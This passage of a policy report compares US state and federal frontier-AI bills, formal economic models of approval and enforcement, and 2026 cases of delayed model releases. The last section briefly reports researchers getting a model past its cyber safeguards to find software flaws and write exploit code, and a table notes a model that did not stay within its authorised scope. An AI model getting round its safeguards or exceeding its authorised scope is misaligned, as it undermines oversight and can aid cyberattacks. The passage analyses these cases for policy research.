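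California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This is a firmer basis for enforcement than the FTC has with a voluntary promise, because the state does not have to prove that the failure would have mattered to a consumer. But developers still have an incentive to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a commitment to stop at a particular test result. The fine is also small for these companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue.

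New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the only part of the bill that depended on the model's danger rather than the developer's procedures. The amended act dropped it, which leaves management-based regulation that closely follows California's approach. The act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's, and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

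Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group of laws, which Singer and colleagues trace to California's example. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Such audits add less if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, because a company with a weak framework can then get a clean report. None of the three states requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

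### Federal bills with compulsory early access

Several federal bills would require developers to give the government early access to their models. On 29 September 2026, the day the six companies signed the White House accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release.

Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 would give this access to the NSA, which also designates models under the June order. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker's summary of the bill, developers would have to register their frontier models and give the agency the weights at least 21 days before bringing a model to market. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) records that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July and that it went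 to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Warner's bill sets 21 days, fewer than the 30 in the voluntary framework, but it would give the NSA much more access, including the model's weights. The June order leaves "access" undefined. Testers who hold the weights can remove a model's safeguards and examine how it behaves without them. This fits the bill's definition of a frontier model, which covers any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). Testers can hardly judge what modification would do without being able to modify the model. The drawback is that a second organisation has to guard the weights against theft.

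A capability-based definition can include a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, but it leaves developers less sure in advance whether the law applies to them.

Senator Josh Hawley's older bill, S. 2938, would assign the testing to the Department of Energy. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the testing as a mandatory federal review of the most powerful models, which the department would have to set up within 90 days of enactment. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025.

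### The Senate negotiators' draft

Three senators began negotiating a broader bill in 2026: Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms that Senate aides and others close to the talks gave to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

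A duty of care is a general duty in the National Academies' classification. On its own it would do little before a release, because courts usually consider whether precautions were reasonable only after something has gone wrong. One proposal in the talks would change this by letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

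The power to block would make this draft the most restrictive of the bipartisan plans, at least on paper. In September, the negotiators had not settled important points, including how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. The senators had published no text, so the draft could still create anything from an approval regime to a power that the government almost never uses.

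### The FRONTIER Act in the House

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill.

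The bill adds duties as developers grow. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must, before or at deployment, publish a report that includes the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must also publish a framework, register with the department, summarise the risks of internal use every three months and hire an outside auditor each year. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the department.

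The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and fail the assessment. The adequacy test is hard to apply because the verifier must weigh everyday benefits to millions of users against a small and disputed chance of disaster, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

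Verifiers would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier another seven to say whether those actions are good enough. Because this schedule is not tied to model releases, a very large developer could launch a model between two assessments, although the department could demand an extra one at any time. A verifier could not itself stop a model, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

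The secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of the model by emergency order. A provisional order would take effect at once and last for up to 45 days. The developer could ask the department for a hearing, but before a final order it could go to court only to claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Breaching an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

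These powers are broad, but the bill also limits the government. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that reason, as they may have done with Anthropic's models in June.

Two provisions could weaken the scheme over time. The bill lets the department raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods made dangerous models possible with less than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. This immunity might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but the main penalty for poor assessments would then be losing the licence.

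The July text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. Such duties are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately shared its own bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, links the bill to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would apply to companies that develop very large models, but only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer.

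The government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend the model.

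Anthropic's draft sets thresholds of harm close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the model would presumably stay available until the judge ruled, whereas the House bill suspends it while the parties argue. The House bill is safer if the government is right about the danger, but Anthropic's draft does less damage if the government is wrong or abuses its power. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a high bar. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers has caused harm on this scale. But both texts cover the risk of harm, so a court or the secretary could act before any such harm occurred.

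### The bills after the November elections

Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Thune and Cruz will no longer decide what the Senate and its Commerce Committee take up, so the future of their draft with Klobuchar is particularly uncertain.

Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

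Other members want to go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Representative Ted Lieu's narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would allow the secretary of homeland security to order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents.

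After the election, a federal law is more likely to reach a vote than to take effect. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and they will not have a two-thirds majority in either chamber, so they could not override a veto alone. Mandatory requirements would therefore need Republican votes and probably the signature of the president, whose June order disclaimed any authority for licensing.

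### The laws and proposals compared

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Duty before or at release | Who checks | What can hold back a release | Penalty or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing | The provider, then the internet regulator | An incomplete filing | Correction orders, suspension, penalties under other laws |
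| EU, AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Evaluate the model and reduce risks; signatories of the code also submit a model report | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | A restriction by the Commission; no consent needed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report on the model | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | No approval step | Up to $1 million per violation |
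| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Register and publish, much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No approval step | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Duties similar to California's | An independent auditor every year | No approval step | Audits begin in 2028 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Developers of advanced models | Give access 45 days before release | The board | The 45-day period | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September 2026 |
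| Warner, S. 5061 | Models with dangerous capabilities | Register and give the NSA the weights 21 days ahead | NSA | The 21-day period | At least $100,000 a day; in committee |
| Hawley, S. 2938 | The most powerful models | Undergo federal testing | Department of Energy | Failure to take part in the review | At least $1 million a day; in committee |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced models | Take reasonable precautions against catastrophe | Undecided | A government decision, open to challenge in court | No text published by mid-September |
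| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Publish a report on the model | Outside auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | An emergency order by the commerce secretary | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaching an order; under revision |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Test the model; publish a safety plan and a report | Registered evaluators | An order from a federal judge | Private draft |

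## Formal models of approval, cooperation and competition

The laws and bills compared so far differ on when the government should assess an AI model and what should happen to a developer that breaks its commitments. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of these choices, mostly for medicines, pollution and accidents. They specify what each player wants and knows, then derive what the players would do. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so they apply to frontier AI only as far as the assumptions do.

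### Rules in advance or judgement afterwards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of deciding what a law requires. Lawmakers can set a rule in advance, such as a speed limit, or they can set a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and leave a court or official to decide after the act what was allowed. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards usually cost more to use, because each company has to work out what the standard requires and each adjudicator has to do so again.

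If a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and each decision under the standard costs d more, the rule is cheaper once there are more than F/d decisions. With invented figures of $10 million for F and $500,000 for d, the rule would pay for itself after 20 releases. Few companies release frontier models, and a test protocol may be out of date within a year, so a regulator might have to rewrite the rule before the twentieth release. Cost alone therefore favours standards for frontier AI and rules for the far more numerous ordinary chatbots that China's filing system covers.

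Kaplow also argues that when a company can cheaply find out what a rule requires, its conduct is more likely to follow the rule than a standard that gets its content only later. This matters more when the act is irreversible, such as releasing a model's weights, because a later judgement cannot undo it. Kaplow also distinguishes when a legal command is given its content from how detailed that content is. The FRONTIER Act contains both a simple rule, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a complex standard, the verifier's judgement of whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk.

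Lawmakers also choose between regulating before harm occurs and making companies pay for it afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) models companies that choose how careful to be and an authority that wants to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions low. Four factors decide which tool works better: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

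Developers know their models better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will use its knowledge to prevent that harm. But this incentive weakens when the company can't pay for all the harm or victims can't trace it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, its developer has assets of $2 billion, and victims could trace the harm to the developer half the time. The expected harm is $200 million, while the developer's expected damages are 0.02 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $20 million. The developer would turn down a $30 million safeguard that removed the whole risk. The largest developers could pay much more than $2 billion, so the argument for regulation is strongest for smaller companies and for harms that would bankrupt any developer.

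*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone does not reduce risk to the right level because the regulator knows too little about the risk. Liability alone also fails because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. By this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity for licensed verifiers has a real drawback, since it removes one of the two incentives for careful work.

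### A company that knows more than the regulator

Shavell's authority sets requirements without examining each product. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a regulator that decides whether to approve each product, using evidence that the firm supplies. Both prefer good products, but the regulator has the higher standard. The firm has one product and starts with a better estimate of its quality than the regulator has. It can run up to two tests, whose results are public, and then submit the product or give up. Tests and submission both cost money. If the regulator approves a product of quality x, the firm receives x and the regulator receives x − k, where k is the quality the regulator demands.

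An example with invented numbers shows where the errors come from. Let quality be the share of trials a product would pass in the long run, and let k be 0.44. The firm privately knows whether its product is "strong", with the equivalent of 3 passes in 7 earlier trials, or "weak", with 2 passes in 7. After one public success, the estimated quality is 4/8 = 0.50 for a strong product, which is good enough, and 3/8 = 0.375 for a weak one, which is too low. The regulator sees the same single success in both cases, so if it always approved at that point, firms with weak products would submit them too. When weak products are common, the regulator does best by rejecting some of these submissions at random, often enough that firms with weak products gain nothing by always submitting early. It therefore sometimes rejects a strong product and sometimes approves a weak one.

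The veto still improves what reaches the market. Firms with the worst products expect to fail and give up, so the regulator never has to catch them. The regulator has much more trouble catching products just below its standard. A government that counted only the models it rejected would therefore underestimate the effect of an approval regime and could miss its main weakness.

In the model, making submission more expensive counterintuitively leads to more approvals of bad products, because the regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality and becomes more trusting. After short testing, bad approvals are more common among firms with low testing costs, which are usually the large ones. After long testing, the pattern reverses. Carpenter and Ting found support for the predictions about bad approvals in observational data on new American drugs.

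Every test in this formal model is public, but an AI developer can run a capability test in private and never disclose a bad result. The regulator in the formal model also has a veto, which neither the June 2026 order nor California's law provides. Without a veto, a developer has less reason to hold back a poor AI model, so the benefit of deterrence largely disappears.

### Who sets the bar

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, drop the assumption that the firm starts out knowing more about its product and ask how the amount of testing depends on who has the power to decide. An "informer", such as a drug company, pays for research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. An "evaluator", such as a patient or a regulator, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both players start with the same belief about the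 product and see the results as they arrive.

If a good product is worth 1 to the evaluator and a bad one means a loss of 9, the evaluator breaks even on approval when the probability of a good product is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, and it is willing to approve from that point. Suppose that the initial probability is 0.6, research is free and nobody minds waiting. A company that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it application will stop testing as soon as the probability reaches 0.9, which happens with probability 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. One in ten of the approved products is bad, so about a sixth of all bad products are approved. The evaluator gains nothing from the research, because it approves exactly where it breaks even.

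An evaluator that can keep asking for more evidence can set a higher standard. But the company pays for the tests, so a higher standard makes it abandon some products that further testing would have shown to be good. An evaluator that commits in advance to a fixed standard takes this into account and sets a somewhat lower one. Both sides then do at least as well as when the evaluator can always ask for more. This is a reason to publish the criteria, whatever their level. A classified benchmark can produce little of this benefit, because a company must know the standard for it to affect how long the company keeps testing.

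When research is free and delay causes no losses, a committed evaluator achieves the best possible outcome, with no errors of either kind. If testing is expensive enough or delay causes large enough losses, the single-application arrangement produces the most total welfare, even though it gives the evaluator the least power. Companies give up on fewer good products, and good products arrive sooner.

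That second result, which critics of licensing could cite, depends on a measure of welfare that includes only the payoffs of the company and the evaluator. A patient who takes a bad drug bears most of the harm, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. Counting those victims' losses would require an evaluator that represents the public. The single-application arrangement also assumes that someone can see the evidence and refuse the product. Under the June framework, the developer decides on release and nobody has to publish the results, so customers cannot take the evaluator's place.

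### The enforcement pyramid

The approval models cover a single decision about a single product. In practice, a government deals with the same few developers repeatedly, so what it does after one release affects how they behave before the next. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should make use of such repeated dealings. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its wide base and progressively harsher sanctions toward the top.

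The players are a company that can comply or evade and a regulator that can be lenient or strict. A company gains most in the short run by evading a lenient regulator. If it evades and the regulator responds with strict enforcement, both do worse than if the company had complied and the regulator had stayed lenient, because they spend their money on lawyers and inspections. In a single encounter, each has reason to distrust the other. Repetition allows a better outcome if the regulator follows four steps:

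1. It begins with persuasion and assumes good faith.
2. If the company evades, it moves up one level.
3. If evasion continues, it keeps moving up, as far as closing the business.
4. When the company complies again, it moves back down.

The next table pairs the levels of the original pyramid with similar powers in AI law or proposals. No government has all of these powers over frontier models.

| Level, from the base up | Similar power over frontier models |
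|---|---|
| Persuasion | Testers report a flaw and ask the developer to fix it |
| Warning | A formal demand from the European Commission to reduce a risk |
| Civil penalty | A fine under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 |
| Criminal penalty | Prison for wilful breach of an emergency order, under the FRONTIER Act as proposed |
| Suspension of the licence | A temporary emergency order, under the same bill |
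| Loss of the licence | Withdrawal or recall of a model under the AI Act |

A company does better to cooperate with a regulator than to evade it if g < d × r × E, where g is the money it would save by evading, d is the probability that the regulator detects the evasion, r is the probability that the regulator then escalates, and E is what escalation would cost the company. Suppose, for example, that a developer would save $20 million by skipping safety work, faces a 50 per cent chance of detection and would lose $200 million if the government escalated. It will cooperate only if it thinks the chance of escalation after detection is above 20 per cent.

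This is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted many levels. If the only sanction is a ban, companies may doubt that a regulator would use it for a modest breach, since a ban also hurts customers and employees. The large E then has little effect, because r is close to zero. Intermediate penalties are easier to use and make the next step more believable. The severe sanction at the top still matters, because it gives companies a reason to settle at a lower level.

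The June 2026 framework has only the bottom level of the pyramid. The government has stronger powers outside the framework, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed within days of the order. But when sanctions are imposed under unpublished criteria, developers have little idea what would trigger them or how to get them lifted. In the pyramid, companies cooperate because they expect evasion to bring escalation and compliance to end it. If they can't predict how the government will respond, they may fear sanctions but still have no reason to be candid.

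A more basic difficulty is that the pyramid relies on learning from breaches. A regulator can start gently with a factory that releases a little too much smoke. But if a first breach could help someone start an epidemic, there may be no time to move up the levels, so the regulator needs some power to act before release. It can still use persuasion for lesser failures, such as a late report. Because there are few frontier developers, officials can get to know each company well, but a government that depends on one company's models for defence may hesitate to suspend them.

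### Slow adoption and hard limits

The pyramid assumes that the regulator can recognise a breach, but with a new technology, neither side may know yet which uses are dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model companies in many sectors that choose when to adopt a productive new technology, while society gradually learns about its uncertain harms. The companies gain from higher productivity but don't bear all the damage, whereas a planner acting for society counts the full damage as well as the gains.

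The best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, so adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Starting slowly lets society learn about the danger before much of the economy relies on the technology. Companies that ignore part of the damage do not follow this path on their own. A rule that applies equally to every sector helps, but it generally isn't enough to achieve the best outcome.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can justify slower adoption when damages are large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. The finding weakens the argument that rapid improvement is in itself a reason to release models sooner. It is less relevant to a 30-day review, because their analysis concerns how widely the economy uses a technology over years. Even if a government reviewed every AI model quickly, use of those models could still spread too fast.

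According to Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, everyone in that model learns from the same public information, which does not depend on what companies or regulators do. Their own model has a regulator and a research lab, which learns in private and chooses how far to develop a technology. The lab wants to go further than the regulator would, for example because it bears only part of any harm. It cannot undo development. The regulator doesn't know what the lab will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

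That policy is a fixed fee for doing risky research, with no further tax up to a hard limit. The argument for it depends on how the lab and the regulator disagree. Suppose, in invented units, that another stage of development is worth 1 to both if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 10 but the lab loses only 1. The lab will continue whenever it thinks safety is more likely than not, while the regulator would want the probability of safety to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the lab's estimate falls below 50 per cent, it stops, and the regulator agrees. Below the limit, a tax on each additional stage would only distort a decision that the lab is better placed to make.

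The danger is between 50 and 91 per cent, where the lab is optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, given the same information, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and it can grow just because no disaster has happened yet. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst case is a lab that learns nothing for a time and then, because no bad news arrives, becomes just confident enough to keep paying. The regulator's losses can then be unlimited, whereas a hard limit stops the lab however confident it becomes.

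If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the limit as its own beliefs change, but not in response to a lab's private assurance that its model is safe. This gives governments a theoretical reason to have their own testers, since a regulator that cannot learn has no sound basis for relaxing the limit. The policy resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision without meeting all the usual rules. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had tried sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

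To apply the result to frontier models, a regulator needs something measurable to limit, and training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The model also leaves out liability after harm, which Shavell would combine with regulation. Its recommendation comes from planning for the worst case, so a regulator with good information about how developers learn could do better on average with another policy.

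### Racing companies

Koh and Sanguanmoo study a single lab, so their model has no competitive pressure to take risks. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use evolutionary game theory to model a race for AI supremacy in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. They ask separately when safe behaviour is best for the group and when evolution would select it.

A simplified race between two companies, with invented numbers, shows why the answers can differ. Each company is either careful or careless. The winner gets a prize of 1, and two companies of the same type are equally likely to win. Careless companies work twice as fast, so they always beat careful ones and finish twice as many races in a given period. But in each race, they lose their winnings to a disaster with probability p.

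Two careful companies earn 1/2 each per period. Two careless ones earn 2 × (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1 − p each, so the careful pair does better when p is above 50 per cent. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless expects 1/4 from being careful and 2 × (1 − p) × 3/4 = 1.5 × (1 − p) from being careless. Being careful is the better choice for that company only if p is above about 83 per cent. Between 50 and 83 per cent, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but each has reason to be careless.

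Below 50 per cent, punishing all risk-taking makes the companies worse off, because they lose speed that was worth the risk to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) identifies this problem with unconditional sanctions in a richer model. In its alternative, companies can either go their own way or make a binding agreement to act safely, and peers or an institution can sanction those that break it. The paper reports that such commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario it considers for a short race.

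In this model, joining is voluntary, but a company that breaks its pledge is penalised. The White House accord carries no such penalty unless the FTC or a state wins a case. The result therefore supports enforceable pledges but gives little support to pledges without a penalty. The result applies to races that end soon, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which adds networks of companies with unequal influence, stresses that the behaviour society should want depends on how long the race lasts.

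Who bears the harm is just as important. In the two-company example, a company that causes a disaster loses only its own winnings and no one else is harmed, which is why a 40 per cent chance of disaster can look acceptable. If most of the damage falls on the public, policy should not be based on what is best for the companies as a group, and mandatory care makes sense over a much wider range.

The companies in these race models are simple programmed strategies, so the results show what the assumptions lead to over many rounds. A simulation with language models as developers and regulators would look more realistic, but their choices depend on their training and the wording of the prompt, so the results would be evidence about the language models themselves. Evidence about companies has to come from what executives and engineers do when their own money is at stake. Of the formal models described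 here, only Carpenter and Ting's comes with a statistical test on real decisions.

### A fixed and a flexible review compared

None of these models estimates the cost of a particular review. The example below does so with invented numbers, to show which quantities determine how a fixed 30-day review compares with a flexible one that averages two weeks.

Suppose delaying a model costs $20 million a week. The model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would cause $10 billion in harm, and the developer always repairs a flaw that the reviewers detect. Without a review, the expected harm is 0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million.

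A fixed review that detects half of such flaws prevents $100 million of expected harm. Its 30-day delay (about 4.3 weeks) costs about $86 million, so the net gain is about $14 million. The flexible review costs $40 million. If it detects a share d of the flaws, its net gain is $200 million × d − $40 million, which exceeds $14 million when d is above about 27 per cent.

This apparently strong case for flexibility depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the fixed review's detection rate at half.

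| Assumptions | Net gain from the fixed review | Flexible review beats the fixed one if it detects more than | Flexible review beats no review if it detects more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $14 million | 27% | 20% |
| Chance of a flaw is 1% | −$36 million | 4% | 40% |
| Harm is $100 billion | $914 million | 48% | 2% |
| Delay costs $5 million a week | $79 million | 44% | 5% |

With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the fixed review does more harm than good, so a flexible review could outperform it and still be worse than no review. The flexible review has to detect 40 per cent of flaws to be worth having. If the harm is $100 billion, the saving from a shorter review hardly matters, and the better design is almost always the one that finds more flaws. Much of the disagreement over review periods may therefore be about the size of the worst case.

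The assumption that developers repair every flaw favours cooperative review, since the June framework requires no repairs. If developers repaired only 80 per cent of the flaws that a flexible review found, while the law made them repair everything the fixed review found, the flexible review would have to detect about 34 per cent of flaws to be the better option. The example also counts delay as pure loss, but a developer that uses the waiting time for its own final tests loses less than $20 million a week.

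### When developers withhold information

Suppose, still with the original figures, that the flexible review detects 40 per cent of flaws when developers share everything they know. Its net gain is then $40 million, compared with $14 million for the fixed review. If developers hide the relevant evidence for a third of the flawed models, and reviewers miss all of those flaws, detection falls to about 27 per cent and the flexible review loses its advantage. If they hide it for half, it only breaks even. The effect is almost the same if the developers of those flawed models stay out of a voluntary scheme, because the other models still go through the review and bear the delay.

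A longer review can have the same problem. If the fixed review relies on the same documents, and developers hide evidence for a third of the flawed models, it detects only a third of all flaws and loses $19 million, while the flexible review still gains $13 million. The case for the fixed review then depends on whether its reviewers are harder to deceive, for example because they get the model's weights or because lying to them is a crime.

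Henry and Ottaviani show that the outcome is the same if the company sees its test results in private, as long as it can prove what it chooses to disclose and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. An evaluator that knows a company ran ten tests but receives only eight results can assume the worst about the other two, while one that doesn't know how many tests there were has to take the eight at face value. A duty to register dangerous-capability tests before running them would give reviewers some of that knowledge, and developers could accept the same duty in a voluntary agreement.

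Outright lying is harder to deal with. In an earlier draft, Henry and Ottaviani (2014), *Research and the Approval Process*, the company can misreport its findings but faces an expected penalty, which grows with the size of the lie, if the product turns out to be bad. In equilibrium the company always exaggerates, but the regulator knows its incentives well enough to work out the truth. The regulator also benefits, because the expected penalty discourages companies from pursuing unpromising products. It therefore does best with a limited penalty, so that the company still exaggerates and incurs the expected penalty.

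That conclusion requires the regulator to know the company's costs and the range of results at which it would keep testing. No government knows this about a frontier developer, so officials who tried to correct for exaggeration could easily correct too much or too little. A penalty for lying also applies only to what the company knows, so a developer may prefer not to run a test if a bad result would create legal trouble and skipping the test would not.

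## Four model releases delayed, restricted or withdrawn in 2026

The formal models rest on assumptions about how developers and officials behave. Four releases between June and September 2026 give some evidence of what they do. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI later put GPT-6 Astra through the voluntary review and released it in stages, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

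| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | A way around Fable's cyber safeguards | Cyber abilities close to those of Mythos | "Critical" cyber rating from OpenAI itself | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | White House offices, then the commerce secretary | OpenAI, with a government review | OpenAI |
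| Authority | Export controls | A request | Voluntary framework and company policy | Company decision |
| Duration | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | In stages from 3 September | Planned October release dropped |
| Known changes | New safeguard, with more false alarms | "Many changes", none named | Public version refuses advanced cyber requests | None reported |
| Undisclosed | The government's evidence and criteria | What reviewers objected to | The review's standards and American findings | Detailed test results |

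All four cases involve a disrupted release, so they cannot show how often review changes a model or how many models pass through without trouble. They involve two companies that already worked with government testers, under one administration, and three of the four concern cyberattacks. Nobody knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed on sale, or whether OpenAI would have made the same changes to GPT-5.6 without the government. The first case does show that government testing before a launch does not always protect a developer from a ban afterwards.

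### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary review and well before the agencies finished the framework. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not make any model proof against every jailbreak.

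At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

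The letter gave no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence. The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the ban removed very little risk. But Anthropic ran those tests itself while its best product was off the market, and the government has published no assessment to compare them with. Officials may also have worried more about other techniques that this one might lead to.

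On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both products on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The earlier return of Mythos 5 suggests that officials cared at least as much about who was using the model as about how well its safeguards worked.

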